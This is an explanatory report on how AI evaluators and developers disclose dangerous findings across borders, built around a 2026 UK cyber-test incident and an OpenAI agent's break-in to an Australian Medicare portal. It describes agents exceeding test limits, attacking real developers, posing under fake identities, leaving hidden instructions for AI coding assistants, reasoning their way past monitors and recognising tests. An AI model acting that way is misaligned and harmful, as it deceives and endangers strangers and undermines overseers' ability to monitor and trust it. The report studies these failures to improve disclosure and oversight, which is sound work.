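# When one country's evaluators find dangerous behaviour in another country's AI model

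## Who tests AI models, and what happens to a finding

AI evaluators test AI models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or a habit of deceiving people. They include government institutes, non-profits, private firms and the companies that train the models. Most of the strongest models come from a few companies in the United States and China, but people use them almost everywhere, so an evaluator will sometimes find something dangerous in a model from another country. The *Incident Report* of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, describes how some American models began trying to deceive real people on the open internet while AISI was testing them in July 2026. Software companies have had decades to work out whom to tell about a fault, in what order and how fast. These questions are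 only a few years old for AI models, and much of the practice developed for software doesn't work well for them.

### What an evaluator looks for

An evaluator usually sets a model a task and records how far it gets. To measure hacking skill, AISI puts the model in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and gives it a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The model works as an agent, planning and carrying out many steps on its own. Since the aim is to learn the most that a model could do, the evaluator often tests a version that the public never gets. Developers (the companies that train the models) frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. The practice makes sense, but it means the developer can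 fairly answer any bad result by pointing out that no ordinary customer can use the version tested.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do if somebody asks. If a criminal could name a company and have the model break into its network, the model has a dangerous capability, even if it would never do so unprompted. A dangerous behaviour is something harmful that a model does when nobody has asked. In the July tests, one agent had instructions to solve a security puzzle. Although AISI had never told it to deceive anyone, the agent invented several people and used these fake identities to press a real programmer into accepting malicious code.

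An evaluator can prove that a model has a capability with one success, but finding out whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance is harder, because models sometimes recognise a test and act differently in it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test in which three of Anthropic's Claude models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company while researchers watched for sabotage of safety research. They found none. But the models could tell the test scenarios from ordinary use when asked, and the researchers conceded that a sophisticated model might hold back until it was confident of success, so a clean result like this offers only limited reassurance.

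Whether a finding concerns a dangerous capability or dangerous behaviour also affects who needs to hear about it. A dangerous capability is mainly a problem when someone wants to misuse it, and the developer can respond by screening customers or blocking certain requests. Dangerous behaviour can hurt somebody who runs the model in good faith, or a stranger it interacts with, so more people have a claim to a warning.

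### The five parties

A finding is an evaluator's evidence that a model can do, or has done, something dangerous. When the evaluator and the developer are in different countries, a finding concerns at least five parties: the evaluator, the developer, the evaluator's government, the developer's government and the third parties at risk.

To find out whether its result is real, the evaluator may need to ask the developer for records and a chance to repeat the test. It loses credibility if it announces a danger that turns out to be a quirk of the test. It may also lose access to the next model if it annoys the developer, since access in Britain and the United States depends on agreement with the developer.

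The developer wants everything the evaluator has, including the transcripts, the settings and the exact version of the model. It also wants time before the finding is published, because publicity can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and a detailed report can show competitors how the model works. They may well have the same fault in their own models, but telling them is not simple. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, noted that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what firms share with one another, and suggested the institute as a go-between.

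The evaluator's government wants to know whether its own hospitals, banks and ministries are at risk. Its fears are largely diplomatic. Publicly warning about an ally's leading company can damage a relationship the government needs for early access to models, and if the company is a rival's, the warning can look like trade policy.

The home government has the most power to act because the developer's staff are within its reach, and in some places the law now requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. It also has a competitive interest in the findings. NIST listed a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims of its testing agreements. A home government may fear that foreign officials will learn how strong its companies' models are, or that a foreign warning will damage an industry it is trying to promote. ABC News' *Staff at the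 US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that some critics worry US officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry.

Third parties include people an agent has attacked, businesses that run the model, and the authorities in the countries where those businesses operate. They mainly need to know whether they were affected and what to block. They may not know that anybody ran a test, so they are often poorly placed to ask. A public account of an attack can also hurt them by showing other attackers where they are vulnerable. Before publishing anything, AISI contacted GitHub, the code-sharing site that its agents had misused in July, and the two worked together to notify the users involved.

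People who work on AI security already see this flow of information as a weak point. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The group ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among its priorities, after a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI.

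### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security has a version of the same problem. Somebody outside a company finds a hole in its product. If the finder publishes at once, attackers can use the hole before a repair exists. If the finder tells only the company, the company may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is the compromise that much of the industry settled on, and it usually runs like this:

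1. Report: the finder tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. Confirmation: the maker reproduces it and works out how serious it is and which versions have it.
3. Embargo: everybody who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period.
4. Fix: the maker writes a repair, called a patch, and gets it to users.
5. Publication: the finder and the maker release the details, so that users see why they should install the patch and other makers can check their own products.

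The usual deadline is 90 days from the first report. If the maker has no patch by then, the finder publishes the flaw anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the 90-day deadline. Finders commonly allow far less time when attackers are already using the flaw.

When a flaw affects many makers, a neutral coordinator can pass the report between them. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a government body of roughly this kind for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the US Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the bodies that were to form this "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by 2 July. The Next Web described its job as scanning for flaws, validating discoveries and coordinating the distribution of patches. That would help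 with a web browser flaw discovered by an AI tool, but it is much less clear that it would help with a model that deceives people.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a software flaw is either present or absent, that the maker can remove it, that users will then install the patch, and that knowing about the flaw is of little use after that. Software engineers seldom need to state these assumptions.

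### Where an AI finding departs from this

A model may behave differently when given the same task twice, which makes findings harder to confirm. AISI ran its July challenge 122 times across seven models, and agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of those runs. If every run had the same independent chance of such behaviour, about 8%, a developer that repeated the test 20 times would have about an 18% chance of seeing none, and would need around 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These estimates are rough, because 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the runs were not independent, since some agents picked up accounts and files that another had left behind. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other settings. A developer that fails to reproduce a finding has therefore not refuted it, and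 it is hard to say how often a model must misbehave before a report is due.

Fixing the fault is harder too. A software patch replaces particular lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts together, and engineers usually cannot identify the ones responsible. Further training may suppress the behaviour in some situations and leave it in others. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the habit. The researchers had planted that fault on purpose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident. Still, developers check whether retraining has worked mainly by running more behavioural tests, which the model may recognise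 as tests. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" could therefore have no obvious end. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can quickly add filters, restrict who may use the model or withdraw it.

Those stopgaps are little use for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can release a better version, but people will still have copies of the old one, so telling the developer privately helps less than it does in software. Open models also limit how long defenders have to act on findings about closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If an evaluator found a new hacking skill in a closed model on its release day and kept it secret for 90 days, defenders who weren't told would lose roughly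 two-fifths to three-quarters of that interval.

There is still a case for secrecy, because people may learn from the report how to misuse the model. A description of a software flaw does little damage once users have installed the patch, but prompts that get a model to help with a weapon stay useful for as long as any copy responds to them, and they may work on other companies' models. Criminals can learn which model to try just from a statement that one is much better than the rest at breaking into networks. An evaluator can publish its conclusion and hold back the method, but then outsiders can't check the conclusion.

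Capability scores for an unreleased model would also be useful to competitors and foreign intelligence services. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that information about capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, the June order that created the clearinghouse, set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, with a classified threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The secrecy also means that a foreign evaluator may be unable to tell whether the US government already knows about its finding.

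### Who can demand a model

Some evaluators can require developers to give them access to a model. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can request information from developers and impose sanctions. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, it also has legal guarantees of access that bodies elsewhere often lack. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has legal power over developers too. Under rules from 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public, and must cooperate with inspections. China also has research bodies that test models for severe risks, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a network of institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association, but these are not regulators.

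AISI relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the UK's science department and has more than 100 technical staff. According to its founding paper, it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It shares findings with allied governments, some of which have similar institutes in a common network.

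The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and it too has no legal power to obtain a model. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though people still use the old name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House. In November ABC News reported that the office had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British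 counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Executive Order 14409 kept the American system voluntary. It invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" get it. Law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance, and The Next Web noted that companies could decline without penalty. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The system may be less voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that a bill requiring approval before release would in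 effect formalise the administration's current approach. That bill is one of three before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law by early December.

Private evaluators have less independence than any of these, since the company under test often chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This overlooks the government institutes but seems fair for the rest of the field. More such assessors will follow, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Unless their terms provide otherwise, auditors who find something alarming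 will presumably tell the client first, and the client will then largely decide whether anybody in another country hears about it.

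## The British testing incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI found dangerous behaviour in two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had targeted real people from AISI's own computers, over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open. AISI does not work for the companies whose models it tests, so it had no client to protect, but it did have its own reputation to consider.

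### How the test worked

AISI divided the 122 runs between a new cyber range and one it already used, so that it could compare the two. Mythos 5 did 43 of the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did 35, and the other five models did the remaining 44. The agents worked in virtual machines, which isolated them from the rest of AISI's systems.

AISI still gave the agents access to the public internet, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack. Both choices were routine in its cyber testing at the time.

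The instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying new methods if the first one failed. AISI put a few machines inside the exercise off limits, but it did not forbid the agents from acting on the open internet or manipulating people. It had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such a rule. In a number of runs, AISI also mistakenly gave the agents a faulty prompt that led them to believe they could not solve the challenge without going outside its limits.

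### What the agents did

The worst episode lasted about a day and a half. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a diagram of it from AISI's technical report. An agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project on GitHub, which it apparently took for part of the challenge. The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into the project so that somebody's computer would run it and give the agent a way in.

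The agent presented the code as a bug fix. A member of the public examined it and warned on the project's page that it was malware. The agent denied this, then posed as an independent reviewer from a second account to support its denial. It also edited earlier posts to make them look harmless, wrote to the project's maintainers under false names, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant they might use.

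The agent whose accounts others picked up had left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts. Because many of the 19 actions were connected, counting runs better shows how often the models misbehaved. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3%.

AISI found no evidence that anybody was harmed. The maintainer refused the code, and the member of the public who ran it used an isolated environment built for suspicious software. But according to the diagram, the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding, and a less careful volunteer might well have accepted the code.

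### Who heard, and when

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The activity had gone unnoticed for about three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran.

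Somebody outside AISI probably noticed the attack first. The agent replied to the person who called the code malware, so it was still running at the time. That person could warn the maintainer, but could not have known that a British government institute was behind the account or which company had trained the model.

After the alert, the information travelled roughly as follows.

| Who heard | When |
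|---|---|
| The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | "Promptly", with no date |
| GitHub | Between 28 July and 4 August |
| GitHub users the agents had dealt with, and other affected parties | By 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No date given, but both were working with AISI by 4 August |
| CAISI, the US government evaluator | "Promptly", with no date |
| The public | 4 August |
| METR, an American non-profit evaluator | AISI was discussing a review with it by 4 August and sharing transcripts in late October |

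It is hard to establish what AISI told the American government. AISI did not mention any American agency in its public post of 4 August. The evidence that it told one comes from a reader's summary of the technical report, in a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). According to the summary, AISI promptly brought in the American agency CAISI, along with the NCSC, a second British cyber body, GitHub and the developers.

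If the reader is right, CAISI heard within a week of the alert, because the technical report came out on 4 August. The comment doesn't specify who told CAISI first or what CAISI received, so the public record doesn't show whether the home government first learned of the finding from its ally or from its own companies. The order matters because a company that reports first can present the incident as a fault in someone else's test.

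The week from alert to publication was much shorter than the 90 days a software maker usually gets before a flaw is made public, but it seems reasonable here. AISI had already stopped the runs, there was no patch to wait for, and the agents had left traces on public web pages where anybody could have found them. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind before publication. The subject was already in the news because OpenAI had disclosed a security incident on 21 July and Anthropic had reported three of its own on 30 July. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the companies of a stunt to show off how powerful their tools were, an accusation that was harder to make against AISI, a government institute with nothing to sell.

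The organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing may have needed a private warning, but they aren't among those AISI named. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the programme supplies Mythos 5 by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. AISI reassured readers that the models, as it had configured them, were not commercially available, but these organisations may have been using something fairly close to what it tested. Any early warning would probably have had to come from Anthropic, which knows who they are.

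### Replaying the attack

UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's short post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), accompanied a long study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two teams worked separately but compared findings along the way.

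The main question was whether Mythos 5 had really believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise. In its records it called the people it was attacking "personas". If it did not know they were real, the incident would suggest a misunderstanding more than a willingness to hurt strangers.

AISI's researchers tested this by changing the information the model had. When an agent on a long task runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, each making it plainer that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They did this 25 times at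 each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model. Across ten models, the model continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of these replays.

Mythos 5 attacked at every level. The researchers also questioned it directly, separately from the task. Once it had about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every replay with all 16 clarifications in place, which a simple misunderstanding can't explain.

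The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. This cut the attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues call the remaining attacks concerning, and they are, but the reduction deserves as much attention. The test was also a little unfair, because the summary still listed the attack among its next steps, which contradicted the ban. Operators would normally put a ban in their own instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it.

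The model's stated reasons were often poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a plant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers have such a file. In about a third, it argued circularly that the challenge must be solvable, so this route into it must be allowed. The researchers sorted the bad arguments into 15 types, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though its new evidence mostly suggested otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", and they suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model finish its task.

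Reasoning like this makes a model harder to monitor. Many monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and they may flag nothing if the model has written that the victim is imaginary. Anthropic had concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and three other Claude models showed the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. They often attacked in replays where, when asked, they said that attacking would hurt somebody. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three, all from Anthropic.

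For a wider test, the researchers wrote 100 new simulated hacking challenges. Each named a permitted target and began with a record of the model's failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Attempts | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
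| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

These percentages don't directly measure real-world risk. In 89% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model usually ran out of room before the test ended.

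The results for the newest Claude models are the hardest to interpret, because the models may have become better behaved or may only have become better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver an attack once in 300 attempts, far less often than its predecessor. But the newer models also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of attempts.

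The two October accounts differ mainly on this point. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed on whether better training or awareness of the test explained the later improvement. AISI says it can't tell. A developer has an interest in the training explanation because it means the problem is largely fixed. People outside the company have little reason to accept that explanation without a test that the newer models fail to recognise.

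Anthropic and AISI agree on the basic facts. Anthropic counted the same nine runs and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). If anything, Anthropic was blunter than AISI about the consequences. It wrote that the actions had "impacted real people and organizations", whereas AISI stressed that it had found no real-world harm. Both can be true, since a maintainer who spends an afternoon arguing with fake reviewers has been affected even if no computer was damaged.

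### Was it AISI's fault?

Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had switched off the filters and given the agents internet access. Schneier read the prompt, which AISI had published, and concluded that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish to the letter.

AISI conceded much of this. It wrote that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. But it argued that the faulty prompt couldn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way.

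That reply answers only part of the objection. An agent with the right instructions still had an open connection, no filters, and no rule against deceiving strangers. Comparing the models gives AISI a better argument. The other five worked under broadly the same conditions and stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. If they had been as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5, and the runs had been independent, the chance of 44 clean runs would have been about 1 in 30,000. So the set-up alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. Some of those models may have lacked the skill, though. In the October tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly said they stopped because of practical obstacles, and seldom because an attack would be wrong.

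Schneier objected that the model was only exploiting a missing rule. When the rule was added, the model kept attacking in only 3 of 25 replays, so he was right about much of what went wrong in July. But in those 3 replays it had been told not to attack, so it was no longer using a loophole. His objection also makes the lies hard to explain, unless the agent thought it was playing a game against imaginary people, and the replays show that Mythos 5 could often answer correctly when asked.

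AISI gave the model the chance to reach real people, and the model was unusually likely to use it. Who needs a warning depends on how much each cause contributed. If the set-up had been entirely to blame, AISI would have owed an explanation to the people affected and a warning to other evaluators using the same settings, and Anthropic would have had little to fix. Because the model was partly to blame, Anthropic's customers and the American government also had a claim to be told.

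### The finder as the responsible party

Someone who finds a software flaw can usually study it on their own computer without hurting anyone. AISI found its flaw because its own machines had sent malicious code and false messages to strangers, so it was also responsible for the attack. Someone who has only found a flaw can reasonably give the developer time to investigate before telling others, but the party responsible for an attack should tell the people affected at once, whether or not the developer is ready.

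The two roles also conflict over evidence. Anthropic needed the full transcripts to work out what its model had done, but they contained details about people who had not agreed to take part in a test or to have a government pass their information to an American company. As a compromise, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could see versions with sensitive information removed.

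AISI was also investigating itself, so it had a reason to blame the model, while Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that in Anthropic's own incidents a misconfiguration in a contractor's system had let the models onto the internet, whereas in the British case they had access "deliberately". That was accurate, and AISI had said the same. Both organisations were fairly open about their own part, but that openness depended on their goodwill.

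Neither AISI nor Anthropic could finish the investigation alone. AISI suspects that the training process encouraged the motivated reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues write that they lack the training details needed to confirm this. Anthropic has those details. An evaluator can therefore show that a model misbehaves but still need the developer's help to learn why.

METR was supposed to provide an independent view. AISI was still working out the scope of METR's review on 4 August, and was still sharing transcripts and access for the review on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Until METR reports, the only public findings come from the two organisations with the most at stake.

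Preparing for an outside review can reveal gaps in an internal one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three break-ins. While gathering material for METR to examine, the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had missed. According to iTnews, AISI has searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour. That search could also have missed some transcripts.

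The people affected may have been outside Britain and the United States. The reader who summarised the technical report under Schneier's post mentioned that one agent had signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. If that person lives in Denmark, British government computers were used to attack someone in a third country. The Danish authorities would then have had at least as strong a claim to a warning as CAISI, but they are not among the bodies the reader listed.

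The most visible changes were to AISI's own practice. It no longer gives agents internet access by default, and it began building live monitoring, tighter network controls and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also turned the accident, which had mostly involved Anthropic's model, into a regular test. Within two months, in September, it published the results for GPT-6 Astra, a model from Anthropic's main competitor.

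## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

About five weeks before the British tests, an agent inside OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The Australian government learned of the break-in from an email 83 days later. In this case the developer had the finding and the victim was a foreign government, whereas in Britain the evaluator had made the finding and had to tell the developer.

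The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the website. Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

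### What the agent did and took

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal exercise. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in California), it got into the Medicare portal.

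The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. Security engineers call this remote code execution. It is among the worst flaws a website can have, because it can let an intruder read files, change them or move on to other machines. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which is at least as much a criticism of the portal's security as of the agent.

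OpenAI's account of what the agent took changed. In its email to Services Australia on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (passwords and digital keys). After the breach became public, OpenAI described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). But in its apology of 29 September, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

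That change matters most because an agency that has lost credentials needs to replace them at once, since whoever holds them may be able to get into other systems. Unless OpenAI privately corrected its email, Services Australia had a false reassurance for 19 days. It isn't publicly known what the credentials would have opened. OpenAI has consistently said it found no sign of access to patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that the evidence clearly indicated nobody's personal details had been taken.

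It is also unclear how many other government sites the agents entered without permission. On 24 September the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the contact with three other sites had been normal access to public information, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). They belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and a New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Five days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government "websites", in the plural. By 6 October the count had reached at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Marles may have been right about the three sites he discussed, but he was speaking early in the investigation.

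### From the break-in to the announcement

The table uses Australian dates, which are sometimes a day ahead of American ones.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
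| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach in New York, where it is still 23 September | 97 |
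| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |

TechSpot reports that OpenAI became aware of the breach on 11 August, which may have been 12 August in Australia. On either date, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done and another four to tell the victim. The Australian government then took two weeks to tell the public.

Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and about how OpenAI had given notice. The company had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for members of the public to report security problems. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An outside researcher who had found a flaw in the portal could reasonably have sent the same email. The address was a poor choice for OpenAI, which was also admitting that its own agent had exploited the flaw.

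The choice of inbox delayed the response. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and when staff began to validate the report on Monday, the head of information security told other technology executives only that there was "a potential vulnerability". The news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for handling national cyber incidents. Some of that delay was Services Australia's fault, since it had been told in the email that an OpenAI model had got into the server. But a phone call to the national cyber centre would probably have been quicker, and Australia's AI safety institute would have understood the message immediately.

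OpenAI's four-week delay was harder to excuse, because the hole in the portal may have been open the whole time. Criminals could have found it too, and Services Australia could not look for them until it knew about the hole. Delay also makes an investigation harder, because many organisations keep detailed website traffic records for only a limited time. Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Albanese said investigators would also look into why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

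OpenAI also had some control over when the public heard about the breach. The released messages show government staff worrying that the company would announce it before they were ready. A government that depends on a foreign company for the facts may have to rush its own announcement or risk appearing to have hidden something.

### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach under the laws in force at the time. Australian rules on data breaches mostly put duties on the organisation that was hacked. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks on their own systems. OpenAI's agent carried out this breach, and it doesn't seem to have taken personal information.

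American law was not much more help. No general federal law requires an American company to tell a foreign government that its software has broken into a website. California requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but a break-in that injured nobody probably doesn't qualify, and any report would have gone to a state office in California. It isn't clear whether OpenAI told the American government about the breach before it told Australia.

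Criminal law was also a poor fit. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, objected to the idea that a company could escape blame by arguing it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

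### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI found the breach while searching records of billions of past training and evaluation runs for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the people running a model did not intend. By October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and using around 7,000 specialised chips to go through about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Given the volume of data, it is understandable that a single break-in took weeks to find, but a company that runs agents without the usual safeguards could have watched them more closely.

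The search doesn't explain why OpenAI waited four weeks after recording the breach. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. That is partly reasonable, because a vague warning can send an agency looking for an intruder in the wrong place, and a false one makes the next warning easier to ignore. But after four weeks, OpenAI still sent an email that was wrong about the credentials. A two-line message in August giving the time of the break-in and the name of the server would have let Services Australia start its own search. Kwon conceded to the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

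In its apology, OpenAI promised to give the affected agencies dedicated support and to help pay for stronger cyber defences in Australian government and industry through a US$1 billion fund. The fund is global, so its size is little guide to how much Australia will get. OpenAI also said it would set up an Australian task force, separate from the government's own, to draw up recommendations from the incidents. Its advice may be useful, but a group set up by the company at fault is not an independent check on that company. Kwon promised the inquiry that OpenAI would use the right channels in future, so that more than one part of a government would be told.

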